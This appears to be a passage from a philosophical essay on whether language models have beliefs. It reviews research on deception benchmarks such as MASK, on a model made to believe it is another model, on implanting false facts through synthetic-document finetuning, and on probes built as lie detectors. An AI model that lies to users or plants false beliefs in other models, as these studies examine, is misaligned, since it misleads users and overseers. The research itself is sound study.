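The parameter at issue is the range of behaviour the interpreter considers. If she considers only what happens in the scene, she will conclude that the speaker believes there was a breach and is lying about it. If she also considers what Gemini says about the prompt afterwards, she will probably conclude that it was writing fiction. This matters in practice because, as Smith and colleagues note, the AI company xAI uses MASK in its framework for managing risk.

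They found a different problem in a test about a church with a rodent infestation. The prompt states that the staff know about the rodents, and a visitor asks whether they do. The model's reply confirmed that they did, so MASK did not count it as deceptive. But the reply also included invented reassuring details, including a professional pest control service. A second language model that read the whole exchange classified the reply as deceptive. The verdict depends on which proposition the tester chose to check, since a tester who had asked about pest control would have counted the reply as deceptive.

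### Gemini told that it is Qwen

Smith and colleagues compared these role-plays with a case in which they think a prompt actually changes what a model believes. They gave Gemini a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, saying that it was Qwen, another company's language model. They tried several plain wordings, such as telling the model it was a helpful assistant with a given name and developer.

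The researchers then tried to get the model to drop the role. In the MASK role-plays, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" was almost always enough, and the model said it was Gemini. When the system prompt had told it that it was Qwen, it usually kept saying so. It went back to saying it was Gemini only when the researchers presented convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or used contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's restrictions. The simple request worked when the system prompt instead contained "Pretend you are Qwen", and when the assigned identity was an obviously fictional character.

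The tested models rated the prompts about Qwen as much more plausible than the MASK prompts. Some of this difference came from the ambiguity of "you" in the question, which Gemini tended to interpret as any AI assistant. When the researchers asked about the model specifically, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated the prompts as plausible in most cases.

Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt can change a model's belief about its own identity. They consider the alternative that Gemini is only obeying its instructions, and reject it because an instruction to pretend does not have the same effect. This contrast is less decisive than it looks, because an obedient model would also behave differently in the two cases. A model told to pretend to be Qwen can stop when told that the pretending is over without disobeying, but a model told simply to be Qwen has no role to stop playing.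 It would help to test behaviour other than self-description, for example by asking the model to look up the price of using itself and seeing which company's website it visits.

The researchers also had to decide how much pressure a belief must withstand. Gemini believes it is Qwen if the belief only has to survive a mild request, but not if it must also survive contrived prompts. The evidence they presented is harder to classify, because a believer ought to change its mind when it sees good evidence. Giving up the claim at that point is therefore a reason to think Gemini had believed it.

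### Why language models are harder to interpret than dogs

One of the reasons Smith and colleagues give for these difficulties is that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. This interferes with the most natural experiment, which is to change the situation slightly and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model held the belief. The change may alter the belief, or the model may respond by playing a part. Sahbane and colleagues' definition relies on an experiment of this kind. When the tester adds the document about fares, a chatbot may treat it as part of a script.

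Interpreters also know very little about what a language model wants. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can often work out what a dog believes from where it runs. With a language model, the beliefs and desires are both unknown, and different combinations of them can explain the same behavior. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him make a weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct him. It evidently did not believe the answer it gave, but it is unclear what it wanted. It may have been trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to give a letter, or it may have wanted to deceive him but been unable to suppress the explanation.

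The remaining difficulty is that a chatbot's speech is nearly all of its behaviour. When a man says that the ice on a pond is safe but walks round the pond, we can tell from his route what he believes. If a chatbot says that a ticket is refundable and later says that it isn't, the interpreter has only the two statements to go on. Asking again and rephrasing the question is usually enough when the model has no reason to lie, and Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the credence behind their other answers. But a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie when asked again. The tester then has to infer its present belief from what it said in other contexts, and role play and shifting beliefs make that inference unreliable.

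These reasons do not show that the definition is wrong. Smith and colleagues still use it, and suggest that agents able to take real actions may be easier to interpret.

### Believing an implanted fact

Another way to study belief is to try to create one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, believe 24 false facts. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to egregious errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

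- Prompting, which tells the model the fact in its instructions. For each fact they wrote 20 persuasive prompts and used the best.
- AlphaEdit, which directly changes the numbers in the model that link a subject to a fact about it.
- Synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbooks and other documents that take the fact for granted.

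The researchers measured what they call the depth of a belief in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot, should write that temperature into the program for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The third measure compares the model's internal representation of the fact with its representations of things it really learned.

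The methods differed greatly in what they achieved.

| Method | Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Does it keep to the fact when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually, except for egregious facts | Often not |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, except for egregious facts | Usually, but less reliably for egregious facts |

Slocum and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give each kind of behaviour, and a different weighting would change some of the labels. A prompted model counts as believing a fact if using it across many tasks is enough, but not if the belief must also survive a challenge. Even for a single method, the label can depend on the task. A model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

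It is also questionable whether a belief must be robust. McCarthy required a machine's beliefs to change reasonably as new information arrives. The second model in the debate was arguing for the truth and could point to real contradictions, so a reasonable believer might well have given in. A model that argued back, as some of the trained ones did, has a more entrenched belief, but the model that gave in could have had a belief too. Telling the prompted model to say what it actually believes is a better test of it, because this distinguishes having a belief from following an order to talk as if one had it. Slocum and colleagues' term "depth" describes these results better than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model believes the fact.

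Leaving out ambiguous responses is a smaller choice that affects the percentages. On open-ended questions about events after the end of the model's original training, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time and the trained one about a fifth of the time. The scores exclude these refusals. If a model declines 50 questions out of 100 and gives the false answer to 40 of the rest, it scores 80 percent if refusals don't count and 40 percent if they do.

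In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a label before each document that stated the fact, so that the model would learn to accept whatever the label stated. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They measured the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the label or the prompt, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. On simple questions about facts the model had not trained on, this share rose from 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

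The original model scores so low largely because of the rule against mentioning the source. When it went along with a labelled fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger count that as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge and not as part of a role. But a woman who says that, according to the timetable, her train leaves at nine usually believes that it does. Without the rule, the original model would count as believing many more of the facts.

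They also rewarded the model in a further round of training for acting on the fact without citing it. This improved most of its scores, but they warn that training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test harder to trust. An instrumentalist has reason to share this worry if the training improves only the behaviour that the test covers. If the training made the model behave like a believer more generally, an instrumentalist would say it had the belief, because on that view behaving like a believer is all there is to belief. When a user questioned the model's answer and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed, the model kept to the labelled fact less often than models trained on documents about that single fact. Without this conversation, the test would have made the methods look more alike than they are.

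### Agents whose actions disagree with their answers

Researchers can test whether an agent's actions are enough to establish what it believes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, collecting a key to unlock a door on the way to a goal. At every step, the agent saw a map of the whole maze, reasoned in words, and chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions and separately asked the model questions about the same positions.

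In three reported cases, the agent walked into a wall although the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases cannot show how common this is, but they raise a difficulty for anyone who hopes that actions will reveal the true belief. The agent's answer suggests that it believed the way was blocked, while its move suggests that it believed the way was clear, assuming it wanted to reach the goal. People make such slips too. When someone reads "pull" on a door and pushes it, we don't conclude that she misread the sign. If we treat the agent's move as a slip, we can still say it believed the way was blocked, but only by relaxing the standard of rationality, and it is not obvious how many such slips a believer may make.

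Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the agent lost by not choosing the best action given the beliefs they inferred from its internal states. The average loss was 0.467 on their scale when the agent had to choose at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first, so reasoning apparently brought its actions closer to its beliefs. But the calculation depends on an estimate of what the agent wanted, which the researchers derived from its choices. That estimate correctly predicted 29.2 percent of new choices before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, while guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent right. Because the estimate is so rough, some of the apparent gap between belief and action may come from a mistake about what the agent valued, and a different estimate could make the gap larger or smaller. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of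 any particular failure.

Agents that use software tools can act in more varied ways. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks repeatedly, for 1,140 runs in all, and compared what they did each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving the tools the same arguments, such as a date or file name. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude's behaviour varied least, followed by GPT-5's, Gemini's and Llama's, both in answering questions and in repairing software.

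These studies measure consistency, and a thermostat is more consistent than any of these agents. But they show that a tester has to decide how finely to describe an action before asking whether it fits a belief. The coding agent that changed the number of retries in an out-of-date settings file might open a file, edit it and run a test every time, and a tester who recorded only the tools would see identical behaviour. The agent's belief about which file is current would show only in the file name, the kind of detail that varied more between runs in these studies. Some of that variation might not reflect a difference in belief, since an agent can search for the same thing in different words. To check whether the file name does reflect a belief, the developer could move the settings to another file, leave a note saying so where the agent will read it, and see whether the agent's next edit is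 to the new file.

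## Whether criteria based on internal states are more exact

Moving the settings and watching the agent's next edit is a test of behaviour, like most tests researchers have run on language models. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any such test without thinking. It stores every possible conversation up to some fixed length, with a sensible reply at each point. When someone types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a proposed counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can converse like a person.

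Suppose an airline used such a table as its chatbot. The chatbot correctly tells a customer that her ticket is refundable, along with the deadline and the refund amount. An interpreter could predict these replies well by attributing to the chatbot the belief that the ticket is refundable. But each reply is a separate entry that someone worked out in advance. If an engineer changed the entry that says the ticket is refundable, the chatbot would still give the same deadline and amount. Nothing inside it carries the information about the ticket and guides all three replies. Many philosophers conclude that the chatbot has no beliefs about tickets, and that belief requires the right internal states as well as the right behaviour.

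Some instrumentalists can accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel gives the extreme example of an object made of solid balsa wood that always acts exactly like someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He says that, according to behaviourists and interpretationists, the object must have that belief too. He adds that such an object is conceivable but presumably not physically possible.

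Block's machine is not physically possible either. If customers used only 1,000 different words and every message were 20 words long, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible opening messages. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, the machine's lookup table would need 10⁴² entries for the first reply alone. Any real machine that converses well must therefore produce its replies from something far smaller, and it probably has internal states that each guide many replies. This is a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of belief in real machines. It doesn't help an interpretationist who says that belief consists in being interpretable, because a theory of what belief is should also be right about imaginary machines. She could exclude the table by adding a condition about who worked out the replies, as she might for Dennett's Martian-controlled puppets, but she would then have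 to look inside the machine to see whether it met the condition.

Language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. Millière and Buckner point out that these models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says the models succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples and often fail when the wording of a problem changes.

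Block's machine is a reason to doubt that instrumentalism is true, but it doesn't show that an account based on internal states would be more exact. That depends on whether anyone can say which internal states belief requires.

### Reading a model's internal states

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2025) recommends, for practical reasons, looking inside language models. Economists can measure a person's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive money, and money may not work as an incentive for it. Engineers can, however, read and change every number in the model and restart it from the same state repeatedly. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to generate text.

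The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to recognise something from a model's internal activity. To build one for truth, they do the following:

1. Collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. Give each sentence to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes at one stage of its processing.
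3. Train the probe to tell the activations for true sentences from those for false ones, without showing it the sentences.
4. Test it on sentences it has not met.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

probability that the sentence is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a sentence's activations lie along that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true.

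### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

A probe can find a pattern that has little to do with belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Testers can measure the share of sentences the probe classifies correctly. If the representation gives credences, they can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A representation fails if, for example, the probe does no better than chance on well-known facts about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained only on falsehoods might be reasonable but wrong. They chose truth because it is much easier to test and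 because true beliefs would explain a model's success. They concede that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially made data. For instance, a model trained to hold a false belief about baking temperatures would score lower on accuracy for learning what its trainers taught it.

A coherent representation classifies a sentence and its paraphrases the same way, and classifies the sentence's negation the opposite way. A representation that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is incoherent. Coherence also has to apply to combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a model's credence that the cup is to the right of the dog is 0.9, its credence that the dog is to the left of the cup should be about 0.9, and its credence that the cup is not to the right of the dog should be about 0.1. Testers can measure how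 far a model departs from these values without knowing where the cup is. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

Uniformity requires a single decoding method to work for different subjects. A tester can train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about numbers. If the model represents truth along the same line for both but in opposite directions, the probe will classify "75 is bigger than 50" as false, and the representation fails the uniformity requirement.

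The last criterion, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it generates text. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then altering the activations that seemed to encode truth so that they encoded falsehood. If such changes make a model's answers systematically worse, it was probably using the representation, and if its answers stay the same, it contained the information but didn't use it.

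### Why the early probes failed

Herrmann and Levinstein drew up these criteria after finding that earlier probes for truth did not work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes did very well on their test sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of those sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the stage of processing and the training method, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner describe the result as worse than chance, which is true only of the lower half of that range, but a probe that only matches chance is also useless as a lie detector.

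Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that searches for coherence and doesn't need labeled sentences, but it also proved unreliable with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think the underlying problem is that many other properties coincide with truth on the available sentences, such as being easy to verify or being believed by most Westerners. A probe for what most Westerners believe could be both accurate and fairly coherent.

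Later work describes the problem with negation in more detail. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in models' activations. One tracks truth in general, and the other tracks it differently depending on whether the sentence contains a negation.

A simplified example shows how this could mislead a probe. Let *g* be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. Let *s* be +1 if the sentence would be true without "not" in it, and −1 otherwise. For "Paris is in France" both are +1, and for "Paris is in Spain" both are −1. In sentences without negations, *g* and *s* are always equal, so a probe that adds *a* × *g* to *b* × *s* classifies them all correctly if *a* + *b* is positive. In sentences with a negation, *s* is the opposite of *g*, so the sum becomes (*a* − *b*) × *g*.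 The probe is then always right if *a* is larger than *b*, always wrong if *b* is larger, and no better than chance if they are equal. The original training doesn't favour any of these outcomes.

Friedman and Duede think that later research has overcome many of these worries. Marks and Tegmark, for example, argue that sufficiently large models have a clear direction for truth that carries over from one set of sentences to another. Friedman and Duede take this as evidence of a representation that meets the criteria of accuracy and uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an earlier version of Marks and Tegmark's paper as weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Both readings are reasonable if uniformity is a matter of degree, but a tester who has to say whether a model meets the criterion could cite this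 research for either answer. Friedman and Duede conclude that there is no consensus on whether these models have beliefs, and they note that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on use unclear.

### Whether the four criteria are exact

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They set no minimum for any criterion and don't say how to weigh one against another.

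Suppose engineers find two candidate representations inside the refund agent. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled questions about fares | 94% | 86% |
| Coherence across rewordings and negations | 80% | 95% |
| Uniformity: accuracy on baggage rules without retraining | 62% | 84% |
| Use: decisions that change as expected when engineers alter the representation | 55% | 20% |

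If the criteria count equally, A averages 72.75 and B averages 71.25, so A is slightly more belief-like. If uniformity counts double, A averages 70.6 and B averages 73.8, so B is more belief-like. If A marks "passengers are entitled to a refund after a strike" as true and B marks it as false, what the agent believes depends on the weights. A minimum of 60 percent on every measure would rule out both candidates, and the agent would have no belief on the matter.

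Uniformity also depends on the tester's tools. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a high level of uniformity will look different as techniques improve, because researchers with a better theory of where to look could find one consistent system where a simple probe shows several. A model's representation might therefore come to count as more belief-like even though the model hasn't changed. They accept this because they want a representation to be useful to researchers as well as to play the role of belief in the model. To that extent, their account depends on the interpreter in the same way as instrumentalism.

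The criterion of use refers back to behaviour, and so brings in the model's goals. This causes little trouble for grammar. If engineers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should become more likely to write "is" and less likely to write "are". For belief, the expected change depends on the model's goals. If engineers make a chatbot represent a ticket as refundable, an honest chatbot should start telling the customer that it is, while one whose goal is to mislead her should start telling her that it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this makes use hard to test, because nobody has a good overall understanding of what determines a language model's output.

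The other criteria can help here where behaviour alone can't. Testers can identify the state that stands for "true" using sentences about capital cities and penguins, which the chatbot has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about. If the representation is uniform, the same state will stand for "true" when the subject is fares. Testers can then check what the chatbot represents when it gives the customer a wrong answer.

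Millière and Buckner describe a check of this kind for grammatical mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can use the probe to check whether the model represents the subject as plural, correct that representation, and see whether the verb becomes singular. If the airline's chatbot wrongly says "refundable" and also represents the ticket as refundable, it has probably made a mistake, and correcting the representation should correct the answer. If it represents the ticket as non-refundable, it may be lying. The airline could not get such direct evidence by rephrasing the customer's question.

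### When a representation aims at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a state can represent the world, even accurately, without being a belief. If someone imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant when she isn't, there is nothing wrong with her imagining, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state without that standard is not a belief.

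By this test, a language model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to help it predict the next piece of text. The model may form a picture of the world because that is an efficient way to predict what people write, but if a simple, false picture led to better predictions, it would fully serve that function.

Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change this. If human raters reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the aim of being true. The same may happen if a camera connects the model to its surroundings, or if developers train it on text they chose because it is true, not text that merely happens to be true. On this view, if two suppliers trained identical models on identical files and ended up with the same weights, but only one had chosen the files for their truth, only that supplier's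 model would have a claim to beliefs. A tester couldn't find this difference by examining the models' behavior and internal states, and would have to ask the suppliers why they chose the files.

Most chatbots are trained to do several things at once, including being helpful and concise, and Hofweber and colleagues don't say how much truthfulness must count in that training. They admit that it is unclear exactly what gives a state the aim of truth. Raters, for example, reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

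They are more exact about credence. Their definition uses the probabilities a language model gives to possible replies when someone asks whether *p* is the case:

credence in *p* = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose someone asks the airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, other forms of assent such as "indeed" 0.1, and "no" 0.1. The remaining 0.6 goes to replies that neither assent nor deny, such as a refusal to discuss individual bookings. Its credence is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The simpler version suggested for practical work counts only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. If belief requires a credence above 0.7, the chatbot believes the ticket is refundable on the full definition but not on the simpler one.

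Testers also have to choose which replies count as assent or dissent. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I doubt it" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of doubt match its credence. If "I doubt it" had a probability of 0.05 and counted as dissent, the chatbot's credence would again be about 0.67. If testers agreed on a list, they would all calculate the same number, but that number might still not be a credence. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street see no reliable way to get from the probability of a piece of text to a degree of belief in what it means.

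This definition uses probabilities from inside the model, but it depends entirely on what the model is disposed to say. Hofweber and colleagues call the result "revealed belief" and say their approach will not work for a model that has learned to lie, so it is unsuitable for the airline's contract, which is meant to prevent lies.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs by examining internal states alone. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A builder who thinks a ladder is probably sound may still treat it as unsound when deciding whether to let his apprentice climb it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief should stay the same unless the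 evidence changes.

The refund agent might treat passengers' statements as true when they claim £40 but ask for proof when they claim £4,000. If so, it probably accepts what they write without believing it. A probe that outputs "true" on small claims would not reveal this, because an accepted proposition can also be accurate, fairly coherent and useful for deciding what to do. To tell acceptance from belief, a tester has to vary the amount claimed and the evidence one at a time.

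One could reply that researchers can use probes while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede don't rule this out, but they say that designing the right set of examples would be a research project in itself. They argue that researchers have to study behaviour to learn what to look for, and they compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover a wide area. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce signals that cover a much smaller area. When they tested those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

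This is convincing as advice about research, but it doesn't make the criteria for belief more exact. Friedman and Duede want testers to vary a model's training and instructions, the kinds of prompt it gets, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. How finely to describe the model's behaviour depends, in their view, on the theorist's purpose. A tester who follows their advice will have better evidence than one who relies on a single probe, but will also have to make more decisions about which evidence counts. Friedman and Duede also think that researchers can answer many practical questions about language models without settling whether the models have beliefs.

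### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel denies that belief depends on internal structure at all. He calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on surface facts, which are fairly easy to observe. Which facts count as surface facts is partly a choice. Behaviourists count only outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences and dispositions to draw conclusions or form intentions, but not the workings of the brain or the details of how a system processes information.

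Schwitzgebel gives the reverse of Block's example. He describes a person whose internal structure is as similar as possible to that of a typical person who believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but who happily buys them, never thinks less of anyone who wears them, and wouldn't agree that they are ugly. It would be odd to insist, because of what is in this person's head, that they believe the dungarees are hideous. He also asks why we would want a word for belief that applied only to creatures with our internal structure. If aliens with a different structure behaved, felt and reasoned as believers do, we would need another word for what we have in common with them, and that word would be more useful.

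Both arguments assume that the surface includes experience, which matters for Block's machine. The machine would presumably have belief\*, which does not require consciousness, but if it has no experiences, he would count it as at best an in-between case of belief. He says the same of AI systems without consciousness, and describes himself as an instrumentalist about belief\* but not about belief. We therefore can't tell whether a chatbot believes something in his full sense without first finding out whether it is conscious, and he expects people to disagree about that for a long time. Belief\* avoids that question, but its conditions are deliberately imprecise.

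### A log of an AI system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets researchers the goal of building a "thought logging" system. It would take a full description of an AI system's computations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of what the AI believes, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might record that the program aims to win, has a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and therefore aims to make that move.

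Such a log would let the airline answer its question directly, but it would have to record more than current methods can detect. To use a probe, someone must choose the proposition in advance and know whether it is true, and probes don't obviously work for goals. Other methods identify which concepts are active in a model but not how they combine, so finding "kill" and "humans" active doesn't show whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The reasoning that some models write out looks like a log, but it is often an inaccurate account of why they gave an answer.

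Chalmers holds that we lack a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Existing theories mostly rely on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, as some cells in the visual system represent edges. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what the system does with it. Chalmers reports that the information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, while the use principle often leaves several contents equally possible. The information principle alone also makes it hard to explain mistakes. If a cell in a frog's brain fires for flies and occasionally for bees, the principle seems to imply that the cell represents "fly or bee", so firing for a bee would not be a mistake. Theorists usually reply that the cell's function is to detect flies. They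 establish this function from the animal's evolution or, for an AI system, from its training.

Chalmers calls the states in the log "generalized propositional attitudes". Like quasi-beliefs, they need not be mental, and even a thermostat plausibly has them. He also thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is really belief are therefore partly verbal. A thought log would therefore need a heading naming the notion it uses. It would also need a rule for what to leave out, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or those most significant on some scale.

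### Choices left to the tester

| Account | What settles whether the system has the belief | What the tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | How useful the attribution is | The threshold, the rival description, the range of behaviour, the interpreter's resources and the standard of rationality |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | How well an internal representation meets four criteria | The test sentences, the minimum scores, the weights and the method of decoding |
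| Hofweber and colleagues | Whether truth is the representation's standard of correctness | How far training has to aim at truth and, for credences, which replies count and what threshold to use |
| Friedman and Duede | They recommend ways of testing and give no criterion | Which contexts to vary and how finely to describe behaviour |
| Schwitzgebel | Dispositions to act, reason and feel | How many of the dispositions are enough and how stable they must be |
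| Chalmers | The right theory of content, once someone has found it | Until then, which theory and which notion of belief to use |

None of these accounts gives an exact criterion as it stands, but examining internal states makes some of the choices easier. The refund agent's auditor and her colleague could not agree on whether attributing a belief to the agent improved enough on his keyword rule. With access to the agent's activations, engineers could look for a state that represents a strike by the cabin crew, whatever words the passenger uses, and change it. If the agent then refused claims it would otherwise have paid, and ignored the word "strike" in claims about birds, that would be good evidence that it was not following the keyword rule. The engineers would still have to decide how many decisions must change, but they would be measuring what the agent relies on instead of how much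 effort a description saves the person using it.

Internal evidence is harder to interpret when it conflicts with behaviour. Suppose a probe that works well on other subjects indicates that the airline's chatbot represents a ticket as non-refundable, but the chatbot tells the customer that the ticket is refundable, processes the refund, and corrects another program that tries to cancel the refund. A representationalist might say that the chatbot is acting against its belief. But if altering the representation does not change this behaviour, the representation fails the criterion of use, and Herrmann and Levinstein would have reason to say that the probe has not found a belief about the ticket.
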